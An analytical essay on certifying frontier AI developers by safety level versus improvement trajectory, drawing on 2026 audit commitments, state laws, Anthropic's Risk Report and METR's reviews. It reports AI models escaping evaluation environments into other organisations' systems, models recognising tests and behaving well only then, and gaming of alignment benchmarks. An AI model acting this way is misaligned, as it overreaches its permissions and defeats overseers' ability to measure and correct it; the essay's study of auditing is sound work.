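# Certifying an AI developer's improvement trajectory rather than its current safety level

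## What a safety certificate can say about an AI developer

A safety certificate is a written statement by an outside body that something meets a safety standard. An aircraft maker needs one before its aircraft may carry passengers, and many factories hold one for how they manage quality. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have until now mostly checked their own work. That began to change in the United States in 2026, when six large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors and Illinois passed a law that will make yearly audits compulsory.

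An outside examiner could certify that a developer's risk is now below some limit, or that the developer is getting safer. The second is easier to achieve, since even a very dangerous company can improve, and it may also be easier to check. Its value is much less obvious when a single failure could kill a great many people.

### Certificates, audits and what they cover

The certifier is the body that issues a certificate and can withdraw it. It first relies on an audit, in which someone compares evidence (records, test results, interviews) with criteria set beforehand and reports where the evidence doesn't meet the criteria. An audit can also end in a private report to the board instead of a certificate. Assurance is the confidence that a reader can reasonably draw from the audit's result, and accountants also use the word for the service of providing that confidence. The broadest term in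 current American debate is "third-party assessment", which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems.

Advocates of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firms that sign off the books of large corporations, and Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. The advocates don't dwell on the limits of a clean audit opinion, which means only that a company's accounts are fair. Auditors routinely give clean opinions to companies that are losing money. Similarly, an AI auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer's safety report is accurate even if the report describes a serious danger.

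So it matters what the certifier examined. It may be a product, such as a single model or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, is largely a product certification. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it involves technical testing of the agents, with retests every quarter. A certifier can also examine a process, such as the steps a developer follows to look for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. Or the certificate can cover an organisation, or at least its management system, as certificates under the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 do.

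Readers easily mistake one kind of certificate for another. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, warns that when major risks lie outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. With frontier AI, much of the risk can lie outside that scope. Several of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 involved models being tested. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A certificate for the product that customers buy would not have covered those tests. This is a good reason to certify whole developers, even though they are much harder to examine than products.

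A safety certificate can make a claim about an AI developer's safety level or its improvement trajectory. The safety level is how much risk the developer's systems and practices pose at a given time, after safeguards. The improvement trajectory is the direction and speed of change in that level, or in an indicator that stands in for it. A level certificate states that risk, or a required safeguard, meets a fixed standard now. A trajectory certificate is awarded for improvement from any starting point, so the baseline, the value from which the certifier measures improvement, is part of the claim. Some trajectory certificates would rest on a record of past improvement and others only on having the means to improve, such as a team that investigates every incident and changes procedures afterwards. A company can have plenty of one kind of evidence and little of the other.

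### Developers A and B

Two invented developers will help to keep the difference in view.

Developer A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, but it is improving quickly enough that this chance halves every year. If it gets through this year without a catastrophe, its chance is 5% next year and 2.5% the year after. Developer B is not improving, and its chance is 0.1% this year and every year after.

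Which of them deserves the certificate?

A limit anywhere between the two figures, say 1% a year, would give B a level certificate but not A. A certifier that looks only at improvement would certify A and not B, even though A is currently a hundred times as dangerous. There is some case for this, because A has shown that it can find and correct faults in its own work and B has not. If A keeps halving its risk, it will eventually be safer than B. How long that would take, and how much danger people would live with in the meantime, is calculated later.

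Part of the disagreement is over whom the certifier works for. A regulator deciding whether A may release a model next month needs to know A's current safety level. An investor who expects to own a share of A for fifteen years also has some reason to care whether A's safety is improving. But both may see the same certificate, and so will members of the public, who mostly want to know whether they are safe.

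The figures for A and B are assumed. No one has measured the yearly chance of catastrophe for any real developer, and the argument for certifying trajectories starts from that fact.

### The accord and the state laws

The choice between a level and a trajectory would be academic if nobody were about to audit these companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out; it is the president's preferred name for the technology.) Mascellino describes four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

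- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses independently whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

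The commitments are voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called them "morally binding" and that officials announced no means of enforcing them. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who told reporters that the accord was a start and would not be the last thing the companies did. He was, loosely, defending the companies by their trajectory.

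The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim for a first compliance review by its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

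The accord also lacks a detailed standard for the audit. Desai complains that it doesn't specify who may carry one out or what would make that person independent, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Another commercial auditor calls for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). Both writers stand to gain from rules that favour established firms, but Desai seems to be right, judging by the accord's wording.

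The accord contains little about the auditor's task. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the task as judging whether a company's control and monitoring systems are operating as intended. That judgement is about process, and it establishes neither the level of risk nor whether the risk is rising or falling. An auditor could find every control at Developer A in working order and write a favourable report, even if the company had a 10% chance of catastrophe that year. The "minimum internal standards" due in January might address this if they include a limit on risk, but the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, includes no such limit.

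State law goes further in some respects. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. Developers must publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

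Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it is the most relevant of the three laws to certification. A frontier developer there must publish a framework covering catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year. According to Transparency Coalition, the developer must also issue a transparency report and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before it deploys a new or modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

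These are mostly duties to publish, to report and, in Illinois, to allow an audit. They do not include a limit on risk. Since each developer writes its own framework, an auditor who checks compliance will largely be checking whether the company follows its own document. Yearly frameworks and audits do produce a series, but whether a reader can infer a trajectory from the reports for 2028, 2029 and 2030 depends on whether the auditors used the same criteria each time.

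AI auditors still have almost no shared standard. Transparency Coalition names the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, as the only generally recognised one, and companies are free to ignore it. California legislators have passed SB 813, which has a state agency convene working groups on standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405, which bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. A Virginia commission is looking into licences. The first auditors under the accord will probably start work before these measures are ready, so they and their clients will have to decide between themselves what counts as a good result.

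None of the schemes discussed here certifies a frontier developer on improvement alone, though a small private scheme could exist. The accord does not provide for such a certificate, nor do the duties listed above under the three state laws. AIUC-1, as Desai describes it, depends on how agents perform in tests. Some arrangements do contain a strong element of trajectory. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company promise, ties stronger safeguards to rising capabilities. A certificate based only on trajectory is best treated as a proposal, and as a temptation for auditors who cannot measure a developer's current level of safety.

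### The case for certifying improvement

The argument below sets out what would have to be true for that proposal to be a good one. It is reconstructed from separate debates about quality standards, company safety policies and incentives, so no single author should be held responsible for the whole.

1. Nobody can measure a frontier developer's safety level well enough to certify it.
2. Auditors can measure whether the level is improving.
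3. Sustained improvement puts a bound on future risk.
4. Organisations with good processes for improving keep on improving.
5. Rewarding improvement moves more developers than a pass mark does.

If all five premises hold, a certifier who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe should certify a developer's trajectory rather than its current safety level. The following sections test each premise.

The first premise has respectable support. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and adds that it is hard to foresee how people will use a system and that experts agree little about which risks matter most. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Still, measuring safety "well enough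 to certify" may not require much precision. A certifier with a limit of 1% needs only enough evidence to tell that A exceeds it, not A's exact figure, and a rough measurement might provide that. The first premise is also in some tension with the second. Improvement is the difference between two levels, so someone who cannot measure either level needs to explain how they can measure the difference accurately.

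The third and fourth premises depend on each other. A's risk has halved every year so far, but this bears on future risk only if the halving continues, as the third premise assumes. The fourth premise is meant to justify that assumption, on the grounds that A improved because of how it is organised and will still be organised that way next year. Without the fourth premise, a trajectory certificate only records past improvement. Even a sound guarantee about the long run might leave the risk over the next twelve months intolerably high.

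The fifth premise is about how developers behave, and it would matter even if a trajectory certificate gave readers very little information. A pass mark most encourages companies just below it. A company far below may give up, and one comfortably above has no further reason to try, whereas a reward for improvement gives both an incentive. This may well be true, but on its own it would not justify telling the public that Developer A is safe, only giving A a prize or cheaper insurance.

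## Measuring a developer's safety level and its improvement

The case for certifying improvement assumes that nobody can measure a frontier developer's safety level well enough to certify it, but that auditors can measure whether the level is improving. Engineers in some older industries have measured safety levels well for decades, and knowing what their measurements look like helps in judging both assumptions.

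### Failure rates in IEC 61508

Chemical plants and railways rely on electronic systems built only to prevent accidents. A controller, for example, might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a range of failure rates. The rate is measured as the chance of failure when needed for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and as dangerous failures per hour for systems that act more often or continuously.

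| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can calculate which band a simple system falls into. For one controller with no backup, the average chance of failing when needed is roughly λT/2, where λ is how often a hidden dangerous fault arises and T is the time between full tests. The formula divides by two because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. If such a fault arises once in a hundred years and staff test the controller every year, the chance is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.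 Monthly tests reduce it to 1 in 2,400, which is in the SIL 3 band, although the standard has other requirements for that level. The plant's owner then knows, in the same unit, how safe the controller is and how much the extra testing helped.

Developer A's hypothetical 10% yearly chance of catastrophe works out to about 1.2 in 100,000 per hour, which is slightly too high for SIL 1. Developer B, at 0.1% a year, would be in SIL 2. The comparison is loose because a SIL applies to one protective function, not to a company, but anyone with such figures could easily tell A and B apart.

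Even IEC 61508 is less exact about software than about hardware. Manufacturers can record the rates at which hardware wears out, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in it. The standard therefore mostly prescribes methods for writing and checking software, which get stricter at higher safety integrity levels. These methods are hard to apply to frontier models because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line.

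No frontier developer has anything like a SIL for catastrophic harm. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and testing cannot easily make up for that when the failure is very rare, as the next section explains. Unlike valves, AI safeguards also face attackers. Anthropic concedes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. What is being tested also keeps changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

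The difficulty is greater for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent" and says even that is generous. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't usually make claims about risk in a form anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

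Most developers publish capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they haven't agreed on where those points are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that the thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, or to compare companies' requirements. The paper proposes common thresholds, which for cyber and biological misuse are derived from expected harm. This is close in spirit to a SIL, but the engineer with the valve has years of fault records, and there are no similar records for estimating catastrophic misuse.

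### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The nearest thing to a published safety level is the Risk Report that Anthropic issues under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic rates each threat in words. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ratings for two of the four threats got worse after the first report in February, though neither went above "low".

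One of the two was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised this risk from "very low" to "low", but granted that the evidence could still support "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on a structured argument with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

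Anthropic supports the last of these with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. It concludes from two of them that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. However, a model that behaves well because it has noticed a test could undermine more than one of them at once, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes. Without probabilities for these claims, a reader can't work out how much this matters and can only judge whether the conclusion is convincing.

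The other rating that got worse was for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It got worse because of a gap in Anthropic's use of classifiers, filter models that are supposed to block requests for such help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The company discovered the gap only after the February report.

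The February rating was wrong when Anthropic published it. The safeguards improved between the two reports, at least on this point, because the gap closed in April, but the published rating fell. An auditor who inferred the trend from the two ratings would have wrongly concluded that the safeguards had got worse.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, called the report "a moderately positive update overall", partly because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This is a sensible reaction, but it means that the same report can count as a decline in ratings and an improvement in candour. A certifier who rewarded better ratings would have given Anthropic a reason not to disclose the contractors' chats.

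### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed two sections of the August report, under quite different terms for each.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

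There is no reason to doubt that account of the process. But if developers can veto reviews they dislike, the published reviews will be more favorable than the full set, even if nobody has altered any of them.

The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence instead. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

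METR had much more information when it reviewed the other section, on the risks from AI that automates research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It disagreed about how close they were to Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

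The dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

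This matters for the first premise because even the people with the best access could not settle whether the speed-up was above or below a factor of two, and a speed-up is much easier to measure than a chance of catastrophe. Rough measurements may be enough to show that Developer A, at 10%, exceeds a limit of 1%, but they would not be enough to show that a developer at 0.9% is within it.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations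 were significantly uncertain about it.

In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought that Anthropic had neglected the danger from AI that greatly accelerates research but cannot yet fully automate it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

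METR's reviews suggest the first premise is slightly too strong. Experts can form a view of a developer's safety level, and METR's view agreed with Anthropic's each time. But a certifier can't convert "low" into a rate to compare with a limit, and METR twice agreed with such a rating despite finding serious flaws in the argument for it.

### Grades for audits

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how confident anyone can be in an audit's findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance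 on the company's statements and a view of risk across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

AALs are easily confused with SILs because the names are similar. SIL 4 means that a protective system hardly ever fails, whereas AAL-4 would mean that the auditors' conclusions are almost certainly right, even if they conclude that a developer is extremely dangerous. Auditors could carry out a flawless AAL-4 audit of Developer A and conclude, with good evidence, that its chance of catastrophe this year is 10%.

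A developer also does not become safer by moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2, although its willingness to accept closer scrutiny is a good sign. It may even appear less safe, because auditors who can see more usually find more problems. Anyone who compares this year's audit with last year's therefore has to check whether the auditors had the same access both times.

### What counts as improvement

"We are getting safer" is too vague to audit. A claim of improvement has to specify an indicator (what the auditor measures), a baseline (the starting value), an interval (the time between measurements) and the exposure at both ends (how much people use the system, and in what settings).

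Companies will be tempted to leave out exposure. Suppose a developer's filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests in March and 0.5% in September. The failure rate has halved. If users made 1,000 dangerous requests a week in March and 4,000 in September, the filter let through 10 a week at the start and 20 at the end. In general,

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × average harm per failure,

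and improvement in the middle term can easily disappear behind growth in the others. The last term matters too. An answer from a more capable model may do more damage in the wrong hands, so even 10 failures in September could be worse than 10 in March.

The baseline needs the same care. A company that picks its worst year as its baseline will probably look better afterwards whatever it does, because unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A developer's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other developers' systems already impose, can also fall simply because a competitor has released something dangerous, and a developer should not be certified for that kind of fall.

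In principle, an auditor can measure improvement without knowing the level. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too heavy will still correctly show a loss of two kilograms. Similarly, suppose that a set of tests detects an unknown but fixed share of a model's dangerous faults. If the tests find 40 faults one year and 20 the next, the real number has also halved, whether it started at 50 or at 5,000. This is the best defence of the second premise, and it removes much of the tension with the first.

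The defence depends on the tests catching the same share of faults each year. Suppose the model has 50 dangerous faults in both years, but the tests catch 80% of them in the first year and only 40% in the second, because the newer model is better at noticing when it is being tested. The auditor again finds 40 faults and then 20. Although nothing has improved, the record looks the same as that of Developer A, whose risk really does halve every year.

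Test scores can be a poor measure of an AI model's safety. Developers train models on material that resembles the tests, and Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. The blog post on the August report also notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Saturation is visible in the scores, but a model that has learned to recognise tests may simply look safer than it is.

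### Automated attacks on Anthropic's filters

Developers can measure some improvements fairly well. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a comparison between two ways of finding holes in its biological weapons classifiers. It compared a set of bug bounties, which ran between 20 April and 11 September and paid people for getting past the classifiers, with a new automated system for red-teaming (attacking one's own product to find its weaknesses).

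Anthropic ran the automated system on the same eight questions it had used in the bounties and the same three generations of classifiers. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

Luck is a poor explanation for this result, because the system came out ahead on all eight questions. If it were no better than the human attackers, that would happen about once in 256 attempts. This calculation counts questions rather than the 24 pairs because each question appears three times, so the pairs are not independent. The comparison also has most of what an improvement claim needs: a named indicator, a named baseline, and fixed questions and classifiers.

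Anthropic's ability to attack its own filters improved, but the announcement does not include the figures needed to tell whether the filters themselves became harder to break. An auditor could test this by taking one fixed version of the automated attacker and recording how long it needs to break each generation of classifier. If the time grew with each generation, that would be evidence that the safeguard had improved, at least against that attacker.

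The comparison leaves other things unmeasured, some by choice. Anthropic itself judged the new findings more substantial overall than those from the bounties, and it gives no scoring method, though it plans a fuller account. Eight questions cannot cover every route to a biological weapon. The comparison does not estimate how many people are trying to get past the filters, or how many of those who succeed could build a weapon. It also covers only filters that were running. For eleven months, the larger weakness in Anthropic's biological safeguards was that nobody had noticed they were off for contractors, and better attacks on the classifiers would not have found that.

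When a developer finds more holes in its own filters, it learns that they are weaker than it thought. Repairing the holes makes the developer safer, so an auditor should count the repairs.

### Scores that rise for other reasons

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) raised a more general worry about safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

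Models' rankings on safety benchmarks often closely matched their rankings on general capability. For ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. A developer could therefore improve its scores on these tests just by building a more capable model, and describe the result as progress on safety. By contrast, more capable models were rated less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

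The models in that study are now very old, and the particular correlations may no longer hold, but the point about method still applies. An auditor who wants to credit a developer for safety work needs to know how much the score would have risen without that work. Improvement that comes from greater capability is still real, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect. But greater capability can also increase the harm from each failure, and a benchmark that rises with capability does not measure that increase. Cotra's worry about gaming is a further difficulty, because a developer can raise an alignment score without improving either capability or safety.

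Grades for whole companies can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an index that gives each AI developer an overall grade and separate grades for areas such as existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control. An overall grade lets progress in one area make up for failure in another. This is a strange way to score catastrophic risk, since good marks for disclosure would not help anyone if the company lost control of a model. Letter grades also cannot fall below F, so a company that already has an F can become more dangerous without its grade changing.

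Some scores measure documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed 12 developers' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, publishes ratings of AI companies' risk management using a similar approach.

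The score measures how much of good risk management a company has committed to in writing, and how clearly, so 34% doesn't mean a company is a third of the way to safety. The score is useful because nobody can hold a company to a promise it hasn't made. But a company could double its score by rewriting its framework, without changing what its engineers do. The ranking is also a poor guide to which company is more dangerous. Anthropic's models are much more capable than Cohere's, so Anthropic may well pose the greater risk even though its framework is better.

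### How much of the second premise survives

Auditors can measure improvement in a named indicator if they apply the same tests with the same access each time and report exposure alongside the results. The second premise is the stronger claim that they can measure improvement in the safety level itself. For that, they need evidence that their tests still catch the same share of the real dangers.

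An auditor can estimate what share of faults the tests catch by planting a known number and counting how many are found. Researchers already do something similar with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Anthropic has used them to challenge its own arguments about alignment, though less extensively than it had intended. If the tests catch 80% of planted faults one year and 40% the next, a fall from 40 to 20 in the number of unplanted faults found is not good evidence of improvement. The method's main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

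This remedy somewhat weakens the case for certifying a trajectory instead of a level. If an auditor knows that the tests catch 80% of faults, 40 discovered faults imply about 50 real ones, which is an estimate of the level. It measures faults rather than the yearly chance of catastrophe, but the estimate of improvement has the same limitation. So auditors who can check their tests well enough to certify a trajectory can often say something about the level too, and those who can't should be wary of certifying either. For Developer A, an honest certifier might be able to write that the same tests now find half as many faults as last year, but could not yet write that A is half as dangerous.

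## What a rate of improvement guarantees

Suppose Developer A's risk really has halved every year and will keep halving, so the certifier could certify the improvement after all. The third premise in the case for certifying improvement, that sustained improvement bounds future risk, is then true of A. But the size of the bound depends on A's starting level of risk, so the rate of improvement alone isn't enough to set a bound.

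### Ten years with Developers A and B

The hazard rate is the chance of a harmful event per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. Call today's hazard rate h0, and let it fall exponentially at a rate r. After t years it is

h(t) = h0 × e^(−rt),

where e is the constant 2.718. For a hazard that halves every year, r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives a total of

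H = h0 / r,

and the chance of at least one catastrophe, ever, is 1 − e^(−H).

A finite total hazard matters because a developer whose hazard rate never falls will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, however low the rate. Developer A starts at 10% a year, so its total hazard, H, is 0.1 / 0.69, or about 0.144, and the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe is about 13%.

Suppose two more developers halve their hazard every year, one starting at 1% a year and the other at 100% (one expected catastrophe a year, if the rate stayed there). Their chances of ever causing a catastrophe are 1.4% and 76%. Both have the same r as A, so a certifier who looked only at improvement would give all three the same certificate.

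B's hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year. The two original developers compare as follows.

| Years from now | A's hazard rate | A's chance of a catastrophe by then | B's chance of a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% a year | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.5% a year | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% a year | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% a year | 13.4% | 1.0% |

A's hazard rate starts at 100 times B's and halves every year, so it takes about 6.6 years to fall to B's level. By then, A has accumulated nearly all the risk it ever will. B's accumulated risk keeps growing, but takes about 144 years to catch up with A's. Even an investor who expects to own a share of A for fifteen years faces a 13% chance of catastrophe, compared with 1.5% for B.

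These figures are based on a hazard rate for A that starts at 10% a year and falls continuously from the first day. If A's chance is instead 10% for the whole of this year, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, as in the original description, its ten-year chance is about 19%. The comparison with B changes little.

Half of A's total hazard falls in the first year and three quarters in the first two. A certifier who wanted two years of figures before confirming the trend would therefore have to wait through most of that hazard.

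The trajectory is more useful to somebody who can wait. If A gets through nearly four years without a catastrophe, its next ten years will be safer than B's next ten. A customer could reasonably plan to switch to A at that point, but the public can't postpone its exposure.

### When use grows faster than safety

The hazard rates above are for each developer as a whole. A developer is more likely to report failures per task, which leaves out growth in the number of tasks. If failures per task halve every year while the number of tasks grows fivefold, the number of failures per year is multiplied by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 annually. After three years, it is almost sixteen times the starting number.

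If A's halving were of this kind, its yearly hazard rate would go from 10% to 25% and then 62.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe within three years would be about 62%. Meanwhile, A could publish an accurate chart showing failures per task halving every year.

In general, let the number of tasks multiply by a each year, the chance of failure per task by b, and the average harm per failure by c. Expected harm falls only if

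a × b × c < 1.

If the number of tasks grows fivefold in a year and harm per failure stays the same, a developer has to cut failures per task by more than 80% that year just to reduce total harm. If harm per failure also doubles, it has to cut them by more than 90%.

Slower growth in use also raises the total hazard. If failures per task fall at rate r and use grows at rate g, the total hazard is h0 / (r − g) when r is larger than g, and has no limit otherwise. If A's failures per task halve each year while its use grows by half, its hazard rate still falls by a quarter a year, but its chance of ever causing a catastrophe is 29%, compared with 13% if use stayed constant.

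Growing capability mostly affects c, which is hard for an auditor to measure. A more capable model may also fail in ways that the old count of failures didn't cover. Some risks barely depend on the number of tasks. A thief needs to steal a dangerous model only once, so an auditor assessing the risk of theft would want to know how many people and machines can access the model.

### A bound from counting faults

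So far A's halving has simply been an assumption. For ordinary software there is a way to derive a limit on the failure rate from the work of finding and fixing faults. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, considered a program that starts with N faults, each of which engineers remove when it first causes a failure. They proved that after the program has operated for a time T, its expected failure rate is at most

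N / (eT).

The proof is short. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) repeat it in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* before extending it.

1. Take one fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it stays hidden throughout the time T is e^(−λT).
2. If it has stayed hidden, it adds λ to the program's failure rate from then on. If it has shown itself, engineers have removed it and it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore λ × e^(−λT).
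3. That contribution is small when λ is large, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault by now. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst value lies in between, at λ = 1/T.
4. At that value the contribution is 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more, so N faults together contribute at most N/(eT).

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of operation, the bound is 100 / (2.718 × 10,000), or 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. Another 10,000 hours would halve the bound. The result is so useful because the engineers don't need to know how often any particular fault causes a failure.

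The bound applies to the average failure rate. A single fault with the worst possible rate has a 37% chance of still being there, in which case the true failure rate is about 2.7 times the bound. The bound is also weaker if repairs take several attempts. If a fault causes d failures before engineers remove it, the bound is d times as high.

The theorem requires N, a starting level, which is the kind of information a trajectory certificate leaves out. The theorem does not use the record of past improvement, so two developers with the same N and T would get the same bound even if failures had fallen by 90% at one and 10% at the other.

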